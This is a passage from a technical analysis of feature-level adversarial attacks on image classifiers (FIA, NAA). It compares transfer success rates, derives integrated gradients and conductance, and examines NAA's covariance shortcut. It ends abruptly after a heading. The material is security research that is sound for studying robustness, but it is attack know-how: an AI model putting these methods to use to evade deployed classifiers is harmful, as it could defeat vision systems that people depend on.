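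FIA also beat momentum on every unseen target when Wang and colleagues used three other local models, even though its white-box success rate on one of these, Inception-ResNet-v2, was 10 points lower than momentum's.

At ten steps each, FIA uses four times as many gradient computations as its rivals. *Supplementary* (2021), the appendix to the FIA paper, therefore includes a comparison in which the rivals take 40 steps. These are success rates in percent, again from Inception-v3:

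| Attack | Gradient computations | Inception-v4 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 41.6 | 38.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 40 | 37.3 | 39.2 |
| NRDM | 10 | 60.3 | 38.5 |
| NRDM | 40 | 74.8 | 42.9 |
| FDA | 10 | 42.4 | 31.5 |
| FDA | 40 | 57.3 | 36.8 |
| FIA | 30 + 10 | 83.5 | 71.4 |

Wang and colleagues say the rival attacks tend to get worse with more steps because they overfit to the local model. MI-FGSM did get worse on most targets, but NRDM and FDA mostly improved. With equal computation, FIA's lead over NRDM shrinks from 23 points to 9 on Inception-v4, but is still more than 28 points on VGG-16. Part of FIA's apparent advantage on Inception-v4, which is closely related to the local model, therefore came from the extra computation. The weights seem to matter much more on VGG-16, which is more distant.

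In the same appendix, SI-NI-TI-DIM reached a success rate of 80.7% on VGG-16 and beat FIA on four of the six unseen ordinary targets. It attacks the usual output loss, but takes its gradients from rescaled and resized copies of the image, smooths them, and uses a look-ahead form of momentum. FIA's large gain over plain momentum therefore doesn't show that success rates this high require attacking a middle layer.

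Attacks generated on Inception-v3 had lower success rates against adversarially trained targets, with the drop probability set to 0.1. The table includes PITIDIM, another attack on the output loss that alters the image and the gradient at each step.

| Tested model | MI-FGSM | PITIDIM | FIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 22.9 | 41.6 | 54.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 17.5 | 33.9 | 54.9 |
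| Inc-v3<sub>ens3</sub> | 15.4 | 43.1 | 43.9 |
| Inc-v3<sub>ens4</sub> | 15.8 | 47.3 | 42.0 |
| IncRes-v2<sub>ens</sub> | 7.8 | 31.4 | 23.5 |

FIA's success rate was more than double that of the momentum attack on all five models. On the last three, which went through ensemble adversarial training, FIA beat PITIDIM by less than a percentage point on one and did worse on the other two.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) reran FIA from Inception-v3 in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*. They got 83.3% on Inception-v4 and 71.4% on VGG-16, and came within two points of the original figures on the three ensemble-trained targets. They were presenting a competing attack, so they had no reason to overstate FIA's results. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same result on Inception-v4 (83.2%) but clearly lower ones on the ensemble-trained targets (36.1%,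 37.0% and 20.0%). They don't state FIA's drop probability. If they kept it at 0.3 throughout, that could explain the difference, and it would also make NAA's lead over FIA on those targets look larger than it should.

FIA's gain was much smaller in the 2026 benchmark, where Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the local model. FIA's success rate was 71.2% on VGG-16, against 57.9% for MI-FGSM, and 40.2% on Inception-v3, against 37.4%. On ViT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, FIA did slightly worse than MI-FGSM, at 12.6% against 14.5%. The benchmark used a different local model and image size from the 2021 tests, so it is unclear which change reduced the gain. FIA's doubling of the success rate with Inception-v3 as the local model therefore doesn't predict its gain with other local models.

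### Does masking remove what is peculiar to one model?

Wang and colleagues argue that averaging helps because masking destroys fine detail but preserves the structure of the object. The gradients for features of the object therefore stay roughly the same from copy to copy, while those for features peculiar to the local model fluctuate and cancel out. The features that remain should be the ones other classifiers share. Later papers often take this for granted. For instance, Yang, Liu and Ming (2025) write in *SMP-Attack* that attacks of this family improve transfer by suppressing model-specific feature patterns.

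The ablation fits equally well with a more modest explanation, that averaging just gives a better estimate of what the local model relies on. Suppose one neuron in Inception-v3 has a gradient of 1 in every masked copy but responds to a pattern that no other network has learned. Another responds to a pattern that every network has learned, but its gradient is 3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half. Averaging gives the first neuron a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0, which keeps the model-specific feature and discards the shared one. Wang and colleagues plausibly assume that stable features are the shared ones, but $\mathcal{L}_3$ would also beat $\mathcal{L}_2$ if averaging only removed noise and reduced saturation.

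The best drop probability was lower for adversarially trained targets than for the others, which is slight evidence that masking does more than reduce noise in the weights. The attacker computes the weights on the local model alone, so they contain the same amount of noise whatever the target. If masking only removed noise from one fixed set of weights, the best drop probability should be about the same for every target. *Improving Feature-Level Adversarial Transferability via Diversity Attribution*, which presents a later attack, reports a similar pattern with Gaussian noise in place of masks. In its tests, a standard deviation of 48 worked best for ordinary targets and 32 for hardened ones. Masking probably does change which features get the weight, but these results don't show whether the features that lose weight are the model-specific ones.

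*Supplementary* also has results for other ways of altering the 30 copies, for attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. Gaussian noise gave 65.8%, a median filter 62.5%, Gaussian smoothing 60.2% and JPEG compression 59.8%, all well below the 83.5% for masking. The filters and JPEG compression don't test the noise explanation unless their strength varies, because otherwise they produce the same copy every time and there is nothing to average. Gaussian noise is a better test, since averaging over copies with added noise should also steady the gradient. But the result depends heavily on the strength of the noise, which the appendix doesn't give, so the comparison may be between well-tuned masking and badly tuned noise.

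A more direct test is whether different networks assign similar weights. *Improving Feature-Level Adversarial Transferability via Diversity Attribution* compares weights across four networks, three from the Inception family and ResNet-152. It averages gradients over copies with masked patches, which is similar to FIA's masking, and takes them at the output layer, where the networks' results have the same dimensions. The cosine similarity between networks was only 0.08 to 0.10, where 1 would mean identical directions. The paper's own weights, which use a wider mix of image changes, were slightly more similar across networks, at 0.08 to 0.12, and transferred better.

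The four networks evidently don't share most of what these averages contain. The measurement still can't distinguish the two explanations, because it doesn't include raw gradients and because removing noise would by itself make two networks' weights more alike. It would help to compute the weights twice on the same network with fresh masks. If those two sets agreed almost perfectly while agreement between different networks stayed near 0.1, little noise would be left to remove, and the remaining disagreement would be the model-specific part that masking is supposed to suppress.

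## Attributing the output to each neuron

Zhang and colleagues designed NAA to deal with saturation, which FIA's masking reduces but does not remove. They started from a method that explains predictions by dividing a network's output among the neurons of a layer. In the version they recommend, however, the loss has the same form as FIA's and differs only in the source of the averaged gradient.

### Integrated gradients

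An attribution assigns each part of an input a share of the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, argue that these shares need a point of comparison, because people judge a cause by imagining its absence. They therefore measure attribution relative to a baseline input. For image classifiers they use a black image, which normally gets a score near zero.

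Their example of saturation has a single input and the output $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output has risen by 1, yet the gradient at the input is zero. Their method, integrated gradients, collects gradients along the whole straight path from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The points on this path are $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. When the baseline is black, each point is the same picture at a fraction $\alpha$ of its brightness. The attribution of pixel value $i$ is

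$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha ,$$

where $F$ is the output to explain. In the example the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is one half. The input has moved by 2, which makes the attribution 1, the full rise in the output.

That the shares add up is no accident. Along the path, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \, \partial F / \partial x_i$, and the integral of a rate of change is the total change. The attributions therefore always satisfy

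$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x') ,$$

a property known as completeness. In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over a limited number of points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of gradient computations at between 20 and 300.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, points out that every suitably smooth path between the same two endpoints gives complete attributions, but the division depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of the output $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zeros and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. On the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. Another method changes one input at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the results,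 which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

The original argument for integrated gradients was that its straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, but shows that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class to satisfy other sets of axioms. An attribution can thus be accurate only relative to a choice of baseline, path and axioms.

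### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients from pixels to the neurons inside a network. A pixel affects the output by way of the neurons in a middle layer, so the chain rule splits its gradient into one term per neuron:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} \cdot \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i} .$$

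For a single neuron, Dhamdhere and colleagues keep only that neuron's term, integrate it along the path and add up the results for all pixels. This gives the neuron's conductance,

$$C_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} \cdot \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

Because the terms in the chain rule add up to the full gradient, the conductances in a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. This is true of any layer that no connection bypasses.

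Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler way to write the same quantity. The sum over pixels is just the rate at which the neuron's activation changes along the path, so

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j} \cdot \frac{d a_j}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha .$$

At each small step from black to the full image, conductance multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to that change, then adds up the products over all steps. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that the activation may reverse direction along the way.

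In the previous section's example of saturation, the true-class logit depends on a neuron's activation $a$ through $\min(a, 5)$, with $a = 8$ on the clean image. Suppose $a$ is 0 on the black image and rises steadily as the image brightens. The gradient is 1 until $a$ reaches 5 and 0 afterwards, so the conductance is 5, which equals the amount the logit would fall if $a$ dropped to 0.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an Inception network with 100 ImageNet images, treating each channel as a unit. When they switched off the channels with the highest conductance, the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 of the 5,484 channels. For 97 of the images, ten or fewer were enough.

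Internal influence, a simpler measure, averages the gradient $\partial F / \partial a_j$ along the path and ignores how the activation changes. In the same test, switching off its top ten channels changed the label for only 5 images. Conductance also did best when small classifiers were trained on a handful of selected channels. With five channels, accuracy averaged 68.9% for conductance, 48.5% for internal influence, and 56.9% for the activation multiplied by a single gradient.

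Dhamdhere and colleagues found a different ranking when they switched off one channel at a time and compared the drop in the logit with each measure. The drop had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation, 0.79 with conductance and 0.49 with internal influence. They consider this test biased towards gradient times activation, because switching off one channel is much like taking a gradient.

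### NAA's loss

The attribution that Zhang and colleagues start from is conductance, with a black baseline. To save computation they rely on the zero-covariance assumption, that the gradients before and after the chosen layer do not vary together along the path. They can then average the two parts separately, and the attribution becomes a simple product:

$$A_j \approx \big( a_j(x) - a_j(x') \big) \cdot \mathrm{IA}_j , \qquad \mathrm{IA}_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}\Big(x' + \tfrac{m}{n}(x - x')\Big) .$$

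The first factor is the relative activation, meaning the neuron's activation minus its activation on the black image. The second, which Zhang and colleagues call Integrated Attention, is the gradient averaged over $n$ points on the path. They set $n$ to 30. More points improved transfer in their tests but required more computation.

The attack then runs as follows.

1. **Average the gradients.** The attacker takes the clean image at 1/30 of its brightness, 2/30, and so on up to full brightness. For each picture the attacker computes the gradient at the chosen layer, and the mean of the 30 gradients is $\mathrm{IA}$. It stays fixed from here on.

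2. **Compute the attributions.** At each attack step, the attacker multiplies every neuron's $\mathrm{IA}_j$ by its current relative activation, $a_j(x^{adv}) - a_j(x')$.

3. **Combine them.** The loss, which Zhang and colleagues call the weighted attribution, treats positive and negative attributions separately:

$$\mathrm{WA} = \sum_{A_j \ge 0} f_p(A_j) \; - \; \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} f_n(-A_j) .$$

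4. **Update the image.** The attacker takes an MI-FGSM step that lowers $\mathrm{WA}$, and repeats from the second step until there have been ten updates.

The factor $\gamma$ sets how much the negative attributions count. At $\gamma = 0$, the attacker would ignore them and weaken only the neurons with positive attributions. The transformation functions $f_p$ and $f_n$ determine whether large attributions count more or less than in proportion to their size. For instance, an exponential concentrates the attack on the largest attributions, while a logarithm gives small ones more influence.

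Zhang and colleagues tuned these choices with Inception-v3 as the local model. Success rose as $\gamma$ increased to 1 and fell beyond it. They also tried combinations of logarithmic, square root, linear, square and exponential functions against ordinary and adversarially trained targets. Using linear functions for both positive and negative attributions worked best. They concluded that attributions of either sign and any size are equally important, and used $\gamma = 1$ with linear functions for their main results.

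### The same form as FIA

With these settings the two sums in the loss merge into one:

$$\mathrm{WA} = \sum_j \mathrm{IA}_j \big( a_j(x^{adv}) - a_j(x') \big) = \sum_j \mathrm{IA}_j \, a_j(x^{adv}) \; - \; \sum_j \mathrm{IA}_j \, a_j(x') .$$

The last sum doesn't depend on the adversarial image, so its gradient with respect to the pixels is zero. This leaves $\sum_j \mathrm{IA}_j \, a_j(x^{adv})$, a sum of activations with fixed weights. FIA minimises the same expression with $w_j$ in place of $\mathrm{IA}_j$.

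NAA therefore weights each neuron by its averaged gradient alone. The activation on the black image does not affect the attack. Two neurons with the same averaged gradient get the same weight even if one has ten times the attribution of the other.

The attribution affects the weight only if the transformation functions are nonlinear. For a neuron with a positive attribution, differentiating the loss gives a weight of $f_p'(A_j) \cdot \mathrm{IA}_j$, where $f_p'$ is the slope of the transformation function. For example, if two neurons both have an averaged gradient of 0.5 and their relative activations are 4 and 1, their attributions are 2 and 0.5.

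| Function | Weight at attribution 2 | Weight at attribution 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Square root | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The version that transferred best in the ablation is therefore the one in which attributions don't affect the weights at all, although Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as showing that all attributions matter equally. This doesn't prove that attributions are useless. As a neuron's attribution approaches zero, the square root makes its weight ever larger and the square makes it vanish, so these versions may have failed because they were hard to optimise.

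$\mathrm{IA}$ also equals internal influence, which did badly in the channel tests of Dhamdhere and colleagues. They object mainly that it can have the wrong sign. In their example, a neuron computes $a = -x$ and the output is $a$. For an input of 1 and a baseline of 0, the neuron contributes −1 to the output, but its internal influence is +1.

However, +1 is the right attack weight, because an attacker who wants a lower output should lower this activation, and a positive weight makes the attack do that. A contribution measures how much of the output came from a neuron, whereas an attacker needs to know which way to push the neuron and how strongly. Those tests, in which internal influence did poorly and conductance did well, are therefore not evidence for or against NAA.

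NAA and FIA use the same form of loss, so they can differ only in the gradients they average. One difference is that FIA uses full-brightness copies of the image with some pixel values missing, while NAA uses complete copies at different brightness levels. In the example with $\min(a, 5)$, the activation is below 5 in 18 of NAA's 30 images, so the neuron gets a weight of 0.6.

The other possible difference is the output. FIA uses the true-class logit, but Zhang and colleagues write only that $F(x)$ "represents the output", which could be a logit or a probability. The README that Zhang and colleagues published with their code doesn't specify it either. The choice affects the weights. If $p_k$ is the probability of label $k$ and $Z_k$ its logit, the gradient of the true label's probability is

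$$\frac{\partial p_y}{\partial a_j} = p_y \Big( \frac{\partial Z_y}{\partial a_j} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial a_j} \Big) .$$

With the probability, a neuron that raises every logit equally gets a weight of zero instead of the misleading positive weight it gets in FIA. (Shrikumar and colleagues dealt with the same problem in another way. They used logits and subtracted each neuron's average contribution across all classes.)

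Using the probability would also change how much each darkened image counts in the average. With only two labels, the gradient is $p_y(1 - p_y)$ times the gradient of the difference between the logits. If the logit gradients are equal, an image with $p_y = 0.5$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $p_y = 0.99$. The average would therefore mostly reflect images dark enough to bring $p_y$ close to 0.5.

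The images may contain noise as well. Zhang and colleagues say that they followed SmoothGrad in implementing Integrated Attention, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over copies of an image with random noise added. Their formulas contain no noise, and the commands in the README have no setting for it. Anyone who reimplements NAA from the formulas should first check the file NAA.py for both the noise and the output. (The README's value of 0.5 for "gamma" is a different parameter. It also appears in the command for PIM, a patch-based attack that doesn't use attribution.)

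### Success rates from Inception-v3

Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks at the usual budget and number of steps. NAA and FIA each average 30 gradients and then take ten steps, so neither has an advantage in computation. These are the success rates, in percent, with Inception-v3 as the local model:

| Tested model | MI-FGSM | FIA | NAA | NAA's lead over FIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (white-box) | 100.0 | 98.3 | 98.1 | −0.2 |
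| Inception-v4 | 41.1 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 1.8 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 39.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 | 3.3 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 32.7 | 71.6 | 77.1 | 5.5 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 22.9 | 53.3 | 61.5 | 8.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, adversarially trained | 19.3 | 50.8 | 62.7 | 11.9 |
| Inc-v3<sub>ens3</sub> | 16.0 | 36.1 | 50.5 | 14.4 |
| Inc-v3<sub>ens4</sub> | 16.5 | 37.0 | 50.8 | 13.8 |
| IncRes-v2<sub>ens</sub> | 8.1 | 20.0 | 31.5 | 11.5 |

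With all four local models, NAA's lead is small on ordinary targets and much larger on adversarially trained ones. It ranges from 0.8 to 5.5 points on unseen ordinary targets and from 10.1 to 17.4 points on the three targets with ensemble adversarial training.

Part of the larger lead may come from FIA's drop probability, which Zhang and colleagues don't state. Against the FIA results that Wang and colleagues reported for the three ensemble-trained targets, NAA's lead falls to 6.6, 8.8 and 8.0 points. This comparison across papers is rough, but it suggests that as much as half of the reported lead could come from FIA's settings. NAA is ahead in both comparisons, but its scores come from its own developers, and it doesn't always beat FIA when other groups rerun the attacks.

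### Is the gain due to more accurate attribution?

One of the two reasons Zhang and colleagues give for NAA's transferability is that attribution reflects each neuron's real effect on the output more accurately than earlier measures did. They base this largely on completeness, which is weak support because an attribution that credits the entire output to one neuron and nothing to the rest is also complete. Completeness also holds for the exact conductances, but the approximation may not preserve it.

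Although the attributions themselves drop out in the derivation above, gradients averaged over darkened images may still make better weights, because they give weight to neurons that are saturated on the clean image. But a weight that is accurate over the whole path from black isn't necessarily useful within a budget of 16. In the example with $\min(a, 5)$, suppose the budget only allows the attacker to lower $a$ from 8 to 6. The local model's logit doesn't change, so any effort spent on this neuron is wasted on that model, and the raw gradient of zero is the better weight.

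The effort might still help against a target that saturates at a higher activation. NAA's results fit this explanation, since its white-box success rate is about the same as FIA's but its attacks transfer better. The results would fit other explanations equally well, because the comparison in the table varies the images, and perhaps the output and the noise, at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues' other reason is that the zero-covariance assumption itself helps. They imagine a target that differs from the local model only in its later layers. If the attacker's weights depended on how the local model's early and late layers vary together, they argue, the attack would overfit to that model. They offer the transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support, but NAA gains less over FIA on Inception-v4 than on any other unseen target in the table.

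The two reasons also imply opposite results for NAA with exact attributions. The attack should transfer better if accuracy is what helps it, and worse if the approximation is what helps. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the attack with exact attributions, so their experiments don't support one reason over the other.

Such a test was feasible because, in the form that Shrikumar and colleagues derived in 2018, the conductances of a whole layer take one gradient computation per point on the path, the same as NAA's own averages. Their experiments give some reason to doubt that exactness matters much. On a classifier of handwritten digits, they compared conductance with a single gradient multiplied by the relative activation, using each to predict how the output would change if the most altered tenth of a layer's neurons returned to their baseline activations. The average errors were 457.9 for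 conductance and 457.3 for the single-gradient method in the first convolutional layer, and 255.5 and 255.3 in the second. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from these similar results, because a single gradient can fail badly when a network saturates.

To test exact attribution in an attack, one could keep NAA's images, output, layer and update rule, and replace each weight $\mathrm{IA}_j$ with $C_j / (a_j(x) - a_j(x'))$. Multiplying this weight by the relative activation gives the exact conductance on the clean image. Neurons whose activation barely differs between the black and clean images would need separate treatment, since the division becomes unstable. Higher transfer with these weights would support the claim about accuracy, and lower transfer would support the claim that the approximation helps. If the two versions transferred equally well, one could then give FIA's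 masked copies and NAA's darkened ones the same output and noise, so that only the choice of images differed.

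## Computing the attribution cheaply

Zhang and colleagues calculate that exact attributions would take nearly a million gradient computations at every point on the path from the black image to the clean one, and that the zero-covariance assumption cuts this to one. The 2018 formula of Shrikumar and colleagues also takes one per point, so saving computation is no reason to make the assumption. The remaining argument is that the assumption itself improves transfer.

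### One backward pass per neuron

To compute a conductance in practice, the attacker replaces the integral with an average over $n$ pictures on the path:

$$C_j \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} u_j(x_m) \, v_j(x_m), \qquad u_j = \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}, \qquad v_j = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x_i} .$$

With a black baseline, $x_m$ is the clean image at $m/n$ of its brightness. The first factor, $u_j$, is the output's sensitivity to the neuron and comes from the layers after the chosen one. The second, $v_j$, is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the image brightens and comes from the layers before the chosen one.

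A backward pass computes the derivative of a single number with respect to every value used to compute it. The output $F$ is a single number, so one backward pass gives $u_j$ for every neuron in the layer. But each activation is a separate number, so finding $v_j$ this way takes a separate backward pass for each neuron.

The figure of nearly a million fits the layer that Zhang and colleagues attack in Inception-ResNet-v2, which has 71 × 71 × 192 = 967,872 neurons. Their layer in Inception-v3, Mixed_5b, is smaller, at 35 × 35 × 256 = 313,600. With 30 pictures on the path, even this layer needs about 9.4 million backward passes for one image, whereas the attack itself takes ten, one per step. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they introduced conductance. They limited their ablation study to 100 images because their TensorFlow implementation "didn't scale very well".

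The direct method computes the derivative of each activation with respect to all 268,203 pixel values, then combines those derivatives into one number, $v_j$. Most of this work is unnecessary because a faster method only has to find $v_j$, not the individual derivatives.

### Replacing the average of a product

For any two sequences, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

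$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_m u_j v_j = \bar{u}_j \, \bar{v}_j + \mathrm{Cov}(u_j, v_j), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(u_j, v_j) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_m (u_j - \bar{u}_j)(v_j - \bar{v}_j) .$$

Setting the covariance to zero leaves NAA's product from the previous section. Averaging a rate of change over the path gives the total change, so $\bar{v}_j$ is the relative activation, which requires no gradients. The other average, $\bar{u}_j$, is $\mathrm{IA}_j$, which requires one backward pass per picture.

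They justify the assumption by saying that the earlier and later parts of most traditional networks are independent. The layers do have separate parameters, but the covariance is taken over the images on the path. Both factors depend on the same image, so they can change together as it brightens.

The covariance is zero if either factor stays constant along the path, which happens if the later layers are linear or the activation rises at a steady rate. Saturation alone therefore doesn't make the shortcut inaccurate. In the earlier example, where the logit depends on $\min(a, 5)$ and $a$ rises steadily from 0 to 8, the averaged gradient is 5/8. Multiplying it by 8 gives 5, the exact attribution.

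Real activations probably don't rise so steadily. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron might stay at zero until the picture reaches half brightness. The darker pictures then add nothing to its conductance, because its activation isn't changing. But the output may still be sensitive to the neuron on those pictures, and NAA counts that sensitivity in full.

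*DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a successor to NAA that uses a curved path, simply states that the two sequences have zero covariance. This is harder to believe on its path. Each step follows the sign of the output's gradient, plus random noise, so it tends to raise the neurons that increase the output and lower those that reduce it. If a neuron's $u_j$ changes sign along the path, its $v_j$ is likely to change sign too, although the noise weakens this link.

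### An example where the order flips

A network with two neurons in the chosen layer shows how large the error can be. Let $\alpha$ run from 0 on the black image to 1 on the clean one. The first neuron starts slowly and speeds up, $a_1 = \alpha^2$, while the second rises steadily, $a_2 = \alpha$. The output is

$$F = 1 - (1 - a_1)^2 + 1.2 \, a_2 .$$

The output's sensitivity to the first neuron is $2(1 - a_1)$, which falls from 2 to 0 along the path, so the neuron has fully saturated by the time the picture reaches full brightness. Its activation changes at the rate $2\alpha$. The exact attributions are

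$$C_1 = \int_0^1 2(1 - \alpha^2) \cdot 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 1, \qquad C_2 = \int_0^1 1.2 \, d\alpha = 1.2 .$$

They add up to 2.2, which is also the rise in the output, so completeness holds.

With the shortcut, the first neuron gets

$$\big( a_1(x) - a_1(x') \big) \cdot \mathrm{IA}_1 = 1 \cdot \int_0^1 2(1 - \alpha^2) \, d\alpha = \tfrac{4}{3} \approx 1.33 .$$

The second still gets 1.2, because the output's sensitivity to it never changes. The first neuron now ranks above the second, and the total is 2.53 instead of 2.2. The difference comes from a covariance of −1/3 between the output's sensitivity to the first neuron and that neuron's rate of change. The output is most sensitive to the neuron at low brightness, when the neuron is barely changing, and least sensitive when the neuron is changing fastest.

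The gradient on the clean image alone gives 0 for the first neuron and 1.2 for the second. As in the previous section's example of saturation, this is a poor attribution but the better attack weight on the local model. Lowering $a_1$ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the output by 0.01, while the same change to $a_2$ reduces it by 0.12. An attacker who uses the shortcut's weights would still prefer to lower $a_1$. The exact attributions put the neurons in the right order here, but they greatly overstate the effect of small changes to $a_1$.

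### The number of steps

Zhang and colleagues chose 30 steps, which the example command in their README also uses, after a test in which transfer from Inception-v3 improved as $n$ increased. This test doesn't check the zero-covariance assumption, because adding steps only brings the average closer to its limit, which may be wrong because of the missing covariance. In the example, NAA's rule takes the gradient at the end of each step and gives the first neuron 1.06 with 4 steps and 1.30 with 30, while the exact value is 1. The 4-step result happens to be closer because four steps sample too many bright pictures, where the gradient is small, and this partly cancels the covariance error.

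Using more steps also changes which pictures go into the average. With $n = 1$, the only picture is the clean image, so the attacker uses a raw gradient. The average brightness of the pictures is $(n+1)/2n$ of the original, or 62.5% with 4 steps and about 52% with 30. Transfer might improve with $n$ because the integral becomes more accurate or because the average includes darker pictures. If NAA's code adds random noise, as its use of SmoothGrad suggests, a larger $n$ would also average out more of that noise. Keeping the average brightness fixed could separate the first two explanations, for example by sampling the middle of each step, which makes the average 50% for every $n$.

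### Multiplying each gradient by the change in activation

Shrikumar and colleagues turned their simpler formula for conductance into a program they call Neuron Integrated Gradients. It replaces $v_j$ with a subtraction:

$$C_j \approx \sum_{m=1}^{n} u_j(x_m) \big( a_j(x_m) - a_j(x_{m-1}) \big) .$$

Here $x_0$ is the baseline image. The attacker already runs each picture through the network to compute the gradient, which produces the activations of the whole layer. Subtracting the previous picture's activations from the current ones gives the change for every neuron at once, without per-neuron gradients or an assumption about covariance.

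With four steps in the example, the gradients for the first neuron are 1.875, 1.5, 0.875 and 0, and the activation changes by 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. Multiplying each gradient by the corresponding change in activation and adding the results gives 0.67. NAA's shortcut averages the four gradients equally, which gives 1.06.

With only four steps, Neuron Integrated Gradients is further from the exact value than the shortcut, but it improves with more steps. Its error comes from using one gradient for each step, although the gradient changes during the step. The table gives the first neuron's attribution under different rules.

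| Method | 4 steps | 30 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAA's shortcut | 1.06 | 1.30 | 1.33 |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients, gradient at the end of each step | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| The same, gradient at the start of each step | 1.33 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| The same, average of the two gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step requires one extra backward pass in total, on the black image. The result is exact here because the gradient falls linearly as $a_1$ rises. It won't be exact in a real network, but averaging should usually reduce the error.

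Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods, uses the same subtraction with the gradient at the start of each step, and takes 50 steps by default. According to a comment in its test code, reproduced on Snyk's `captum.attr._utils.attribution.LayerAttribution` page, per-neuron gradients are "not necessary" for computing a layer's conductances. Captum's developers keep the direct method only to check that the faster one gives the same results.

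Captum can also report how far the attributions are from adding up to the change in output, which is a useful check on the number of steps. In the example with 30 steps, the Neuron Integrated Gradients attributions add up to 0.04 less than 2.2, and the gap shrinks as the number of steps grows. With NAA's shortcut, the total is 0.30 too high, and the excess grows towards 0.33 with more steps. A persistent gap is evidence of covariance, but a small gap doesn't rule it out, because positive and negative errors in different neurons can cancel.

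### Passes, memory and error

These are the costs of attributing the output to the 313,600 neurons of Mixed_5b, with 30 steps and the gradient at the end of each:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Arrays kept between pictures | Error that more steps don't remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct formula | 30 | 9,408,030 | 1 | none |
| NAA's shortcut | 31 | 30 | 1 | covariance |
| Neuron Integrated Gradients | 31 | 30 | 2 | none |

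The 31st forward pass is on the black image. NAA can skip it when the transformation functions are linear, so in that version the assumption saves one forward pass per image.

The difference in memory is also negligible. NAA keeps a running sum of gradients, an array the size of the layer. Neuron Integrated Gradients also keeps the previous picture's activations, which for Mixed_5b take about 1.25 megabytes at four bytes per number. Captum runs all the pictures at once by default, which is faster but takes more memory. With 50 steps, the activations and gradients at Mixed_5b alone would take about 128 megabytes. A setting splits the pictures into smaller batches. A program using the direct formula would have to discard each neuron's pixel derivatives after use, because storing them all would take about 84 billion numbers per picture.

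Shrikumar and colleagues' own timings are less encouraging. On their classifier of handwritten digits, Neuron Integrated Gradients took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, while multiplying a single gradient by the change in activation took 14 seconds. Ten times as many steps took less than twice as long, so much of the time must have gone on something other than the steps. They say better batching would help. They didn't test NAA's shortcut, and it would need the same number of gradients, so these timings give no reason to prefer it to Neuron Integrated Gradients.

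In the test from the previous section, where Shrikumar and colleagues reset a tenth of a layer's neurons, going from 10 steps to 100 changed the average error by less than 0.2% in both layers. Ten steps were apparently enough to approximate the integral on this small network. Most of the remaining error probably comes from resetting only some of the neurons, since completeness guarantees the right total only when all of them are reset.

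DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from a baseline back through the network by fixed rules, did better than Neuron Integrated Gradients in this test. Its default version had a 43% lower error in the second layer and took 15 seconds. It also satisfies completeness and doesn't need a path. However, its scores depend on how the network is built, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions. This might matter in a transfer attack, where the weights are supposed to hold for other networks, but the experiment doesn't test that.

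### Whether dropping the covariance helps transfer

Dropping the covariance in NAA could still be justified if it reduces overfitting to the local model. Zhang and colleagues argue that it does, using a hypothetical target model that differs from the local one only in its later layers.

Writing out the exact attack weight from the end of the previous section shows how it differs from NAA's:

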